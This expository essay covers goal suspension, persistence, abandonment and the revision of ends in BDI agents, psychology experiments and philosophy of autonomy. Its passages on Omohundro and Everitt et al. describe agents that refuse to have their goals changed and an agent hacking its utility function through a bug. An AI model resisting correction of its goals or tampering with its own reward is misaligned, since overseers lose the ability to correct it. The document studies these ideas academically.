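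Aborting a goal, unlike deleting it, requires cleaning up. To abort the transfer of a baby between two areas, the nursemaid has to put the baby down somewhere safe and close the gate.

Suspension can need similar care. In *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, Leask, Alechina and Logan describe a later (2017) version of the life cycle, in which an agent must suspend all of a goal's subtasks before the goal itself. Otherwise the nursemaid might suspend the goal of recharging Baby 5 while a nanny kept carrying the baby to the recharge point.

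Here is how that goal might pass through the life cycle:

1. A nanny reports that Baby 5's battery is low. The nursemaid adopts the goal of recharging it, but has no plan yet, so the goal is pending.
2. The nursemaid chooses a plan in which the nanny will carry Baby 5 through the gate to the recharge point and wait until the battery is full. The goal becomes active.
3. Halfway there, Baby 2 starts to crawl towards a ditch. The nanny puts Baby 5 down in a safe place, and the nursemaid suspends first the subgoal of carrying it and then the goal of recharging it.
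4. Once Baby 2 is safe, the nursemaid returns to the goal. Baby 5 has crawled into another area, so the rest of the old plan no longer works. The goal becomes pending again until the nursemaid has a new plan.

To resume properly, the nursemaid must have stored the words "recharge Baby 5" along with the remaining steps of the plan, the place where the nanny left the baby, the baby's charge at that time and the reason for the interruption. The 2017 version also recommends storing a condition for resumption, which here might be that the nanny is free or that Baby 5 has only five minutes of charge left. The second condition matters because a suspended goal can become urgent while the agent is busy with something else.

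Before continuing, the nursemaid must check whether the goal still makes sense. If another nanny has already recharged Baby 5, the nursemaid should drop the goal. It must also check whether the plan still works, for example whether the first nanny has enough charge and whether one more baby would overcrowd the recharge area.

To keep a goal, a person must also remember it. Aenugu explains that someone who turns away from a task briefly can keep it in working memory, the small store of what they are currently thinking about. If they return weeks later, they have to retrieve the goal and its details from long-term memory. If nothing will ever remind them of the goal, they have in effect abandoned it without deciding to.

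An agent deciding whether to continue or suspend a goal may also need an estimate of its progress towards it. Most BDI systems record a goal only as complete or incomplete. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) estimates degrees of completion from the resources a plan uses and the effects it brings about. A rover with two experiments under way and an hour of daylight left could then finish the one that is nearly done and suspend the other. The estimates can also reveal future conflicts between goals. If the rover predicts that finishing an experiment will leave too little charge to get back to base, it can suspend the experiment before it breaks its goal of always being able to return.

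### Choosing among possible futures

The life cycle specifies how an agent suspends a goal, but not how it decides to do so. In GROVE, Leask and colleagues' model, the agent decides by comparing whole courses of action. It starts from all the plans it has for each goal and considers the ways of interleaving their steps. It excludes any sequence in which one step destroys something a later step needs, and any it can't carry out from its present situation. It then takes the first step of one of the sequences it most prefers, updates its beliefs and goals, and repeats the comparison.

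In GROVE, an agent can suspend a goal by putting other steps first, without labelling the goal "suspended". Suppose the nursemaid is on the way to Baby 5 when the report about Baby 2 arrives. The nursemaid's preferred sequence now puts the rescue first and the remaining steps of the recharging plan afterwards, which in effect suspends the recharging. If Baby 2 turns back by itself, the rescue steps disappear and the nursemaid continues to Baby 5. The agent also keeps as much of what it has already done as it can, so it doesn't repeat steps without a reason.

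Commitment is gradual in this model. If the agent equally prefers two sequences that serve different goals, it is not yet committed to either goal. It becomes committed as its actions rule out alternatives. Leask and colleagues require only that the agent's preferences be free of cycles. The agent does not have to score its goals on a common scale, and it may leave some pairs of futures unranked.

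In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent may drop a persistent goal once it believes that it will never succeed. A GROVE agent instead keeps a top-level goal that it cannot currently achieve, in case the world changes. This is sensible if a locked gate prevents the agent from saving a baby, because someone may open the gate, but it is pointless if the baby has died. In his thesis, Leask allows that a sufficiently sophisticated rover might give up even its desire for the boulder, because collecting it is permanently impossible.

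Leask and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as a static world and actions that never fail, the life cycle of Harland and colleagues permits everything a GROVE agent does. The life cycle also permits behaviour that a GROVE agent does not produce, which Leask and colleagues argue is irrational. But a GROVE agent needs a great deal of computation. Two plans of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in about 5.6 trillion. Many of these sequences may be impossible, but the agent still has to find that out. An agent that compared them all after every step would be doing the kind of reasoning that Bratman thought real agents lacked the resources for.

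Leask's thesis therefore adds a bounded version that samples possible futures, and states conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational one. But if each new sample gave a different best future, the nanny might keep turning round. A designer could prevent this by making the agent change course only for a clearly better future, which would restore some of Bratman's resistance to reconsideration.

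### Goal momentum

In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) designed a card game to study how people balance persistence against switching. The game is also part of Aenugu's thesis. Players collect tokens for three suits (cat, hat and car). In the basic version, a suit earns 10 points once it has seven tokens, and nothing before that. In each round, a player chooses a card for one suit and may receive a token. Players can switch suits at any time without a penalty and keep the tokens they have collected.

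The chances of earning a token change every 30 rounds. For example, a cat card might yield a token 80 per cent of the time and the other cards 20 per cent. In the next block, another suit becomes the best one and cat drops to 20 per cent. A player who has nearly finished collecting cat tokens then has to decide whether to persist. Switching only suspends the old goal, because she keeps the tokens she has earned.

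Aenugu and O'Doherty ran four experiments online, with a small bonus for good performance:

| Experiment | Participants | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 540 rounds; chances of 80 and 20, 70 and 30, or 60 and 40 per cent |
| 2 | 49 | 360 rounds; chances of 75 and 25, or 55 and 45 per cent |
| 3 | 67 | As in the first, but players knew the chances in each block, though not which suit was best |
| 4 | 39 | Suits needed 4, 6 or 8 tokens |

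Staying with a nearly complete suit can be the right choice. A player who has six of the seven tokens and a 20 per cent chance of getting the last one each round needs five more rounds on average. Completing a new suit with one token and an 80 per cent chance of getting another each round would take 7.5. Aenugu and O'Doherty therefore compared people with a program that estimated how soon it could complete each suit. In the first two experiments, the program's choice differed from the suit with the most progress in about 40 per cent of rounds. In those rounds, people chose the suit with the most progress more often than the program's choice. Overall, they completed significantly fewer suits than the program.

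People in the third experiment relied less on past progress and performed better, but they still persisted too much. They had to discover which suit was best, so some of their persistence may have come from reluctance to explore. Reluctance to switch does not fully explain the pattern, because people also went back to a well-advanced suit after leaving it.

Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the bias by *goal momentum*:

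momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

Suppose a player has five of seven cat tokens and one of seven hat tokens, and the chances are now 20 per cent for cats and 80 per cent for hats. Finishing the cats takes 10 rounds on average (2/0.2), and finishing the hats takes 7.5 (6/0.8). But the cats have a momentum of about 0.14 (5/7 × 0.2), compared with about 0.11 (1/7 × 0.8) for the hats. A player who chose by momentum would stay with the cats even if she knew the chances exactly. In the full model she also has to learn the rates from experience, so a suit that used to progress quickly keeps some of its value after its chances have fallen.

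The rival models included one in which people look ahead but learn the chances imperfectly, one in which they combine looking ahead with a preference for past progress, and one in which they find the most productive suit and stay with it. Aenugu and O'Doherty included a tendency to repeat earlier choices in every model, so that habit would not be mistaken for momentum. The momentum model fitted people's choices best overall in all four experiments.

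The fourth experiment separated the explanations most clearly. A player with two of four cat tokens and six of eight car tokens needs two more tokens to complete either suit. When fitted to people's choices, the forward-looking models predicted a general preference for the shorter cat suit, which people did not show. The momentum model compares the fraction of each suit collected, so it treats the cars as further advanced. Its predictions were closer to people's choices, but it did not fully capture their tendency to avoid the six-token hats when the suits differed little.

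The momentum model fitted 72 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the third better than the model that finds the best suit and stays with it. The remaining 42 per cent in the third experiment performed better, so some people can use a more effective strategy when they know more about the situation.

In simulations where the chances drifted gradually, momentum did almost as well as looking ahead and needed simpler calculations. It fell behind when the chances suddenly reversed, as they did in the game. The game may therefore make people look more stubborn than they would be in a world where a goal that is going well usually keeps going well.

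Aenugu later applied the model to goals with subgoals in *Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior* (2026), a brain-imaging study of 29 people. Momentum again accounted for their choices, and different neural systems supported goals and subgoals. Holton's *Mechanisms of Goal Commitment and Pursuit* (2024) links commitment to attention. Her participants included patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracked progress towards a goal in healthy participants. The patients were less inclined to persist too long, so they did better on the task.

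### The benefits of giving up

In the card game, a poor suit usually becomes good again, but many goals outside the laboratory do not. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch studies what happens when people have to give up such goals permanently. In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), he and his colleagues distinguished goal disengagement (withdrawing effort and commitment) from goal re-engagement (finding something else to pursue).

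They ran three studies, with 115 students, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who said they found it easier to let go of unattainable goals, or to take up new ones, tended to report greater well-being. In *You've Gotta Know When to Fold 'Em* (2007), Gregory Miller and Wrosch followed 90 adolescents for a year. Those who had difficulty letting go showed rising levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation.

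These studies show associations, and well-being could affect how people handle goals as well as the reverse. Contentment may make it easier to give up a goal, and depression may make it harder to start a new one. The questionnaires also cover goals that people have had to stop pursuing, so the results do not show that quitting is good for someone whose goal is merely difficult.

An agent that revises its goals must be able to judge whether a goal is unattainable and to act on that judgement. If it lacks either ability, its persistence can be a failure of autonomy, but a bad outcome alone does not show that it lacks one.

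Suppose an actress has auditioned for ten years with little success. She knows the odds, thinks the attempt is worth making and has decided to stop at forty. She is managing her goal, even if her friends think she is wasting her time. Now suppose a novelist has concluded that he should stop sending out a book that every publisher has rejected. He still sends it out each month and wishes he could stop. He is not managing his goal, because he cannot abandon it even though he has judged that he should.

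An inventor who has worked for years on a perpetual motion machine may feel no such conflict. He dismisses every engineer who tells him it cannot work, so he never believes his goal is impossible. He is right to keep it by Cohen and Levesque's definition. His failure lies in how he forms beliefs, or in an override that no evidence can trigger. We could identify agents with this problem by asking what would make them reconsider. The actress can name her limit, but the inventor may be unable to think of anything.

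By this standard, most people in the card game have a harmful bias but have not lost control of their goals. They persisted less when the alternatives were better by a larger margin, and less still when they knew the odds. The novelist, by contrast, already has all the information he needs, but it does not help him.

Giving up too easily can also be a failure. Someone who drops each project at the first setback may never pursue any goal long enough to achieve it, even if each decision to quit seems reasonable when she makes it. Bratman's advice to judge a policy over many cases applies to her too. She may do better with a rule such as never quitting on the day of a rejection.

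If the actress stops auditioning at forty, she may start directing plays instead. Wrosch would call this re-engagement. It is easier for her because she still loves the theatre, and auditioning was only one way to work in it.

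## Revising one's own ends

The actress who turns from auditioning to directing has changed how she works in the theatre, but she still loves it. If she stopped loving it, that would be a deeper change. An agent can change its motivators in at least four ways:

- It can replace a derived goal. A student who finds that her train isn't running takes the bus instead.
- It can alter a goal it cannot meet. If she has no time to stay with her friend for the weekend, she visits for a day.
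- It can revise a final end, the philosophers' term for something valued for its own sake. A pianist may stop caring about music.
- It can alter its motivator generators, so that different things prompt it to form goals. A new father starts to notice every open window.

### Changing a goal to fit the world

Planners traditionally respond to a change in the world by revising their plans. In *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, Cox and Veloso (1998) argue that planners often need to change their goals too, and call these changes *goal transformations*. They set out a detailed taxonomy of transformations and built several into a planner, which could select a suitable one when its resources changed and then solve the altered problem.

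Suppose the nursemaid's goal is to fully recharge eight babies, but the recharge point will lose power in 40 minutes. It takes one baby at a time, and a full charge takes ten minutes, so no plan can achieve the goal. The nursemaid could lower the target and give all eight babies half a charge, or reduce the number and fully charge four. If half a charge lasts until morning, charging all eight is clearly better. If a baby needs 80 per cent to survive the night, which takes eight minutes, the nursemaid should charge five babies to that level and look for another way to help the other three.

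The right transformation therefore depends on what the charging was for. This supports a rival description of goal revision as planning. *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* (Paredes and Ruml, 2017) argues that a planner that keeps planning while it acts can easily handle scenarios that other researchers had used to argue for a separate process of goal reasoning. If the nursemaid's planner had the goal of keeping the babies alive until morning, half-charging them would just be a new plan. A program that contained only the goal of charging, with a rule for weakening it, might behave the same way, but only its designer would know what the charging was for. Neither program could evaluate the goal of keeping the babies alive, because neither has a further goal to evaluate it against.

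### The puzzle about final ends

The philosopher David Schmidtz has an example that can be extended to show the difficulty. Kate is a teenager who wants to settle on a career and chooses surgery, which she comes to value for its own sake. Suppose that after twenty years she gives it up to teach science in a school, and comes to value teaching for its own sake too. She was still a good surgeon, so she did not give up because she could no longer succeed. An argument that she cannot have changed this end rationally goes as follows:

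1. To revise an end rationally, Kate needs a standard by which to judge it.
2. If the standard is another end, such as helping people, then surgery was only a means to that end and was never final.
3. If she has no standard, the change is arbitrary.

The second step is too quick. In *Choosing Ends* (2008, first published 1994), Schmidtz points out that someone can run two miles both for its own sake and for her health. If running began to damage her knees, her health would give her a reason to stop, even though it had never been her only reason to run. The puzzle is harder for all of someone's ends together, or for an end that serves nothing else. Four philosophers have given answers that apply to such cases, and each answer can be tested on Kate.

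### Making ends fit together

Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* (1994) that people can deliberate about an end by *specifying* it, which means making it more definite. Kate might specify a vague end of helping people as performing surgery on those who are ill. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson says that a person should choose the specification that gives the best fit among all her ends. No end is always the standard for judging the others, so Kate can judge surgery by how well it fits with family life and her other interests, and on another occasion judge those interests by how well they fit with surgery.

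Richardson also argues against the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that rational choice requires a common measure of value. According to Garver's review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Richardson replies that some of our firmest judgements are concrete. Kate may be surer that she should not have missed most of her daughter's childhood than of any general principle about work and family. She can use that judgement as a standard without deriving it from a supreme end.

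However, Kate could also make her ends fit together by keeping surgery and caring less about family life. Richardson says the "sovereign deliberator", not an ultimate principle, brings deliberation to a close. This explains who decides, but not why one coherent set of ends is better than another.

A second difficulty is that the best fit may not last. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that minor changes in circumstances can radically alter which set of ends is most coherent. If the hospital gave Kate better hours, surgery might fit best again, but only until her hours worsened. She would need to resist reconsidering her career at every change, much as Bratman's planner resists reconsidering a trip.

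### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz answers that people can choose a final end for the sake of a *maieutic* end, which is an end they achieve by coming to have other ends. The word comes from the Greek for midwifery. As a teenager, Kate had the maieutic end of settling on a career, and she achieved it by making surgery her goal. Having something to live for is a wider maieutic end.

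Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it, so someone who chooses surgery in order to have a career need not pursue it only as a means to having one. Similarly, a philosopher may cultivate a love of writing because it will help him get a university post, and still want to write after he retires. It is possible for people's reasons to change in this way, but whether they do is an empirical question.

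He adds that Kate can go on valuing a career without having it as a goal, just as a man always values his car but has to chase it only if the brake fails on a hill. If Kate had wanted only prestige, she would lose her reason to operate as soon as she stopped wanting it. But she can keep operating for its own sake long after she stops looking for a career.

This account explains how Kate could rationally take up teaching if surgery no longer gave her something to live for. It explains less well why she gave up surgery, because the goal of settling on a career comes back only once she has rejected her current career. It also doesn't explain why she chose teaching over law, since either might have satisfied her.

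Schmidtz can partly fill this gap with ends that people never chose, such as survival and the wish to be good at what they do. People can reject these ends, but they need a reason to, so these ends are a fairly stable basis for judging other ends. For example, Kate might choose teaching because she would be better at it than at law.

### Learning what matters

Elijah Millgram argued in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn from experience what matters, much as they learn facts. Pleasure, interest and boredom provide some of the evidence. Suppose Kate helps at a school for a summer and becomes absorbed in a pupil's question about why the sky is dark at night, while operations that once fascinated her now bore her. She can conclude that teaching is worth more than she had thought and surgery less. Because she judges her ends by this evidence, she does not need a further end to judge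 them by.

One summer is weak evidence, since Kate may only be enjoying the novelty of teaching, and surgery may bore her only because she is exhausted. She could test these explanations by teaching through a winter and then returning to surgery after a rest. A critic might say that her interest counts as evidence only if she already has the end of leading an interesting life. A defender can reply that seeing rain is evidence of rain even for someone who doesn't have the goal of trusting her eyes. This reply works only if interest is a good guide to what is worth doing, and the fact that people can be absorbed in gambling is a reason to doubt that it is.

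Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns values that people cannot fully appreciate until they have acquired them. An aspirant partly grasps such a value and acts to grasp it better. For example, Kate may feel that teaching is worthwhile in a way she cannot yet describe, and train as a teacher partly to find out what that is. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic" because they stand in for a fuller reason that Kate expects to have later. On this view, the later Kate is the better judge because she understands teaching from experience.

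Schmidtz says that people sometimes choose a career because they want an attitude they do not yet have, such as wholehearted devotion to the work. This is close to Callard's idea of aspiration, but Schmidtz's chooser serves an end she already has, whereas Callard's aspirant relies on a value she does not yet fully grasp.

Later approval is not enough to justify the change, because a recruit to a cult may also come to approve of having joined. Kate's approval is some evidence that teaching is worthwhile if she could have discovered during her training that it was not, but it is very little evidence if the training would have made anyone approve of teaching.

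### Ends that change without a decision

Some of Kate's ends may change without her deliberating about it. In *The self-organization of goals*, the computer scientist Pei Wang describes how a derived goal can become independent of the goal that produced it. His example is NARS, a reasoning system he designed to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. NARS first uses a derived goal to adjust a number for how desirable the corresponding event is, given all the goals the system has considered. It pursues the event only if the number is high enough. From then on, it processes the derived goal separately from its parent.

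In a conventional program, by contrast, a subroutine ends when the routine that called it no longer needs it. Wang gives three reasons for keeping derived goals after their parent goals are gone. Remembering and checking where every goal came from would use scarce resources. A derived goal may also serve other goals, now or in the future. And a system with limited knowledge cannot be sure that a derived goal is useless just because its parent is gone.

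Wang takes the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 called it "functional autonomy". People may first make music as a means to something else and later do it for fun. Wang calls the wider phenomenon *goal alienation*, which includes cases where a derived goal interferes with the goal it came from. For example, a man who starts saving money to travel may become so attached to saving that he never travels.

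Wang concludes that goal alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. His reasons show that an agent cannot check the origin of every goal, but it could still check a few important ones. The saver could ask himself once a year what the money is for. If he decides that he now likes saving for its own sake, he has endorsed a change he did not plan.

Attachment structures change an agent more deeply, because they gradually modify the generators that produce its motivators and add new generators. They therefore affect which goals arise, how insistent those goals are and how strongly they drive action. Attachment structures help to explain grief for a person, but in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* Beaudoin says that people also form attachments to places, projects, disciplines and ideals. An attachment to a research programme, for instance, may produce questions and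 commitments for decades.

After a year at the school, Kate may notice at once when a pupil has stopped trying, and want to help before thinking about it. A newspaper report about a new operation may still distract her for an hour. Her decision to leave surgery took effect on a particular day, but her generators change more slowly, and she can influence them only indirectly, for example by spending more time with teachers. Beaudoin identifies what changes but gives no learning rule that would predict how fast.

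### Choosing desires by means of desires

The computer scientist Jon Doyle designed a formal framework in which the agent itself directs such changes. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle 1988) represents an agent's state at each moment as a set of beliefs, desires and intentions. The agent can change any of them, although some may be harder to change than others. *Rational self-government* means that it chooses these changes as it chooses actions in the world, by considering their consequences. For example, someone might read about a film partly to find out whether people like her enjoy it, and so whether she should enjoy it too.

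An ideal agent would choose the change with the highest expected utility. Since real agents cannot consider every possible change, Doyle lets them adopt "laws of thought", rules that determine what reasoning they do automatically. He also allows an agent's attitudes to conflict. Until the agent resolves a conflict, its actions can be rational only relative to some of its attitudes, and it has to choose which ones to act on.

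Kate could therefore decide to give up her love of surgery because of her other desires. But if her love of surgery influences the decision, it will count against the change. In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended this reasoning to argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. Suppose the nursemaid cares only about how many babies survive, and could reprogram itself to care only about quiet. It predicts that ten babies will survive if it keeps its present goal and six if it changes. The nursery would be quieter after the change, but the nursemaid does not yet care about quiet, so it refuses to change.

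### When goal preservation follows

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalise the argument and show that it depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. The utility function *u* gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

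total utility = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *γu*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*²*u*<sub>3</sub> + …

where *γ* is between 0 and 1.

In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, so that a constant value per step adds up to ten times that value. The agent expects 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops caring about chess. These numbers are invented, but the three types of agent come from Everitt and colleagues:

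| Agent | How it judges the change | Value of keeping *u* | Value of replacing *u* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting that it will play badly | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent wants to modify itself, while the ignorant agent has no reason either way and so may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. The realistic agent can still modify itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications,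 which left open whether others might make harmful ones.

The proof assumes that the agent has a single utility function, which assigns a definite value to every possible history. It also assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy and knows exactly what each self-modification would do. Neither the agent's utility nor its observations may depend on the modifications themselves. The model leaves out changes that others impose on the agent.

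Having several ends does not by itself break these assumptions. If Kate could measure surgery, teaching and family life on a common scale, she could combine them into one utility function and would have a reason to preserve it. She might stop operating because teaching now did more good, but she would not try to stop caring about surgery. If she has no common scale, she may be unable to use her present ends to rank her life after the change against her life without it. Those ends would then favor neither refusing the change nor going ahead.

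The assumption that an agent follows an optimal policy fails for any agent with limited attention. An ideal agent could keep an end it never acted on without being distracted by it, but thoughts about surgery may keep interrupting Kate's lessons after she has left the hospital for good. Losing her interest in surgery would then help her teach, with almost no loss to her surgical goals, because she no longer operates.

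People also care about what their own ends are. An envious man may want to stop being envious even if he never acts on his envy. The model excludes this desire, because it does not let utility depend on which utility function the agent has.

If an agent is uncertain about its ends, its utility function might change as it learns about values. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent of this kind will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. A designer might avoid this by giving the agent a fixed aim of doing whatever turns out to matter, and letting it treat experience as evidence about what that is. If Kate resembles an agent with this fixed aim, she can move from surgery to teaching without changing her deepest aim. The argument for goal preservation would still apply to that aim, but the aim is so general that she could keep it while changing almost any of the ends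 she would actually list.

Incomplete ends are a simpler exception. If Kate's end is to help people, but she has never decided how to compare a cured patient with a well-taught child, she does not yet have a definite value for every possible future. Deciding how to compare them would add to her end without replacing any of it, so her present end gives her no reason to resist the change.

Still, people do act as the argument describes. A young lawyer may turn down a well-paid job because she fears it would make her greedy. Garver suggests that some people would rather accept their ends without reasons, because ends they support with reasons today may be open to revision tomorrow. Kate, too, might have foreseen that years among teachers would slowly reshape her motivator generators until surgery no longer interested her. If surgery had been the only thing she valued, that prospect would have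 been a strong reason to stay at the hospital. But she also cared about her daughter and was curious about teaching, so she could weigh the loss of her interest in surgery against what she hoped to gain.

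## What makes a motivator one's own

Kate's love of surgery and her curiosity about teaching were both her own, so the conflict between them was within her. By definition, an autonomous agent manages its *own* motivators. On the simplest reading, a motivator is the agent's own if a mechanism inside the agent produced it. This distinguishes the household robot that creates the goal of summoning help from one that follows a remote operator's command.

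But a drug addict's craving also arises inside him. Suppose he hates his addiction, has tried everything to end it, and gives in every time. He may feel that the craving happens to him, and a friend who hides the drug may be helping him do what he wants. A stronger sense of "own" has to explain why his wish to stop is his in a way that his craving is not.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an explanation of what makes a motivator one's own in his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Someone can also want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving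 for the drug, in order to understand his patients, but not want the craving to make him take it.

Frankfurt compares three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug:

- The *unwilling* addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. By taking sides he makes that desire "more truly his own".
- The *wanton* addict may have the same two desires but does not care which one wins. He may reason well about how to get the drug without ever asking whether he wants to be moved by his craving.
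- The *willing* addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be, but Frankfurt thinks he has made that will his own.

In Sloman's terms, an animal with management but no meta-management would be a wanton. It could work out how to satisfy its desires but not consider whether to be moved by them.

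However, a second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is unclear why it should determine which other desires belong to the agent. The addict who wants not to be moved by his craving might also want to be moved by it, perhaps because he thinks artists should live recklessly, and he might not care which of these two second-order desires wins. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if something made that desire his own, and the same problem would arise at every higher level.

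Frankfurt argued that a decisive commitment ends this regress. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work, the commitment "resounds" through every higher level and leaves him nothing further to ask. Gary Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that stopping there is arbitrary unless commitment itself makes a desire one's own, in which case the hierarchy of desires isn't what makes it so. Frankfurt later added that the person must be satisfied with the higher-order desire. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (2014), take this to mean that he has no aversion to it at a still higher level. This stops the regress, because the absence of an aversion needs no further desire to support it. But someone may have no aversion only because he has never thought about the matter.

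### Desiring and valuing

For Watson, whether a desire is one's own depends on where it comes from. In one of his examples, a woman has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees nothing good in drowning the child, so the urge does not reflect even a small value that her love for the child outweighs. More often, people value what they desire, but desire it more strongly than that value would justify.

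In Watson's terms, an agent's *valuational system* consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what is best to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, since something that never inclined her to act would not be one of her values. The unwilling addict is unfree because he is moved to take the drug even though he judges it best not to.

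Watson thinks that values have an authority that second-order desires lack. An agent can reject one of her values only by relying on others, and if she rejected them all she would have no point of view from which to choose. He also thinks that people facing a practical question usually start by asking what is worth doing, not which desires to have. If someone decides that a friend needs help, that judgement alone may make her want to help, and she may then want this desire to prevail over her wish to stay at home.

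Some convictions are not values in this sense. A man whose parents taught him that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving his wife, even though he no longer sees any reason to stay. Watson treats the man's aversion to divorce as more like an appetite, because it persists independently of his judgement.

But people sometimes wholeheartedly choose what they judge to be second best. A woman with an early meeting may think she should go to bed but stay at a party because she loves dancing. Her desire moves her against her judgement, as the addict's craving does, yet it does not seem alien to her. Watson could reply that she values dancing, but less than sleep, so the desire is her own and only its strength does not match her values. This reply would not work for a desire that someone does not value at all but that still seems central to who he is. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister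 argues that such "authentic alienation" is a problem for every theory based on endorsement, and that two distinct forms of endorsement contribute to autonomy.

### Policies about one's own desires

Michael Bratman extended his theory of intention, which explains why people stick to their plans, to the question of what makes a desire an agent's own. On his view, a desire is an agent's own when she has a policy of treating it as a reason. For instance, a manager who often feels vengeful might have a policy of ignoring her wish for revenge when she decides on promotions and giving weight to her wish to be fair. A review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Structures of Agency*, stresses how little the account assumes, since it relies mainly on people's ability to form policies about their own deliberation.

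Policies are a better place to stop the regress than second-order desires, because they connect what the manager does this year with what she did last year and will do next year. A passing wish to be less vengeful need not organise her actions over time. *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* (De Mello Ribeiro, 2022) adds that policies are subject to rational demands for consistency.

Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether the manager could have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it isn't a reason. If so, it is hard to see why the policy would make the desire her own. If not, the policy seems to include a judgement of value, which would make Bratman's account a version of Watson's.

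Bratman can reply that judgements of value often leave a choice open. The manager may think that she could reasonably give more weight either to her career or to her family. If she adopts a policy of favouring her family, she settles the choice without believing that the other policy would have been wrong. This is an advantage over Watson's account. But this reply does not help when she believes that a desire gives her no reason to act, because a policy of acting on that desire looks more like a bad habit than self-government.

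### Unwelcome but characteristic

Sayre-McCord and Smith think these accounts overlook an ordinary sense of "own". An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to get drunk would never move her to act, yet the desire may be so central to her life that she could not honestly disown it. They suggest that a desire or belief is someone's own if it is stable enough under new experience, information and reflection to be characteristic of her. The cause of the stability does not matter. If wishful thinking keeps a mother believing, whatever the evidence, that her son is a responsible supermarket employee, the belief is still her own.

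They think autonomy requires judgements about reasons as well as stable desires. But their account helps to separate two senses of "one's own" in the definition of autonomous agency. An agent has to manage cravings and grudges as well as motivators that it endorses, so the motivators it manages need to be its own only in a weak sense. The stronger sense applies to the standards it uses to manage them. The unwilling addict has such standards but cannot make them effective.

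### Does it matter how a motivator arose?

These accounts all concern how an agent's mind is organised, not how it came to be that way. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the philosopher Alfred Mele described a case that seems to show that history matters too. Ann, a philosopher, has come through her own reflection to value her work above almost everything else. Beth is just as able but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's.

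The next morning Beth wants to be moved by her desire to work, judges that work matters most and plans her life around it. She would keep these values through most new experiences. By every test so far, her devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is. Mele thinks it is not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she is practically unable to give up.

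Watson raises a similar objection to Frankfurt in his introduction to *Free Will*. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions citizens to like their assigned lives, yet they might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. Watson adds in a note that his own account faces the same problem.

Frankfurt accepts that someone else may be responsible for what a person wants. If another man deliberately made the willing addict an addict, Frankfurt thinks both men may be fully responsible for the addict taking the drug. He compares them to two people who happen to flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. On this view, the dean has wronged Beth, but she now governs herself just as well as Ann does.

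This reply explains responsibility better than it explains ownership. Beth had values of her own, and if she still had them she would object to what has happened to her. However, her history need not permanently prevent her devotion to work from being her own. If she could later question that devotion, and after ten years had kept some of it and dropped the rest, what remained could reasonably count as hers.

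The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that considers a motive's history without requiring that history to be of any particular kind. In the test's simplest form, a motive is someone's own if she would not reject it on learning how it arose. Christman adds that her reflection must be minimally rational and free from influences that prevent her from thinking critically. If a man learns that he took up the piano because his father bribed him, he may dislike the bribe but still love the piano, in which case his love of the piano passes. Beth's devotion to work would fail if she found the dean's file and wanted her old life back.

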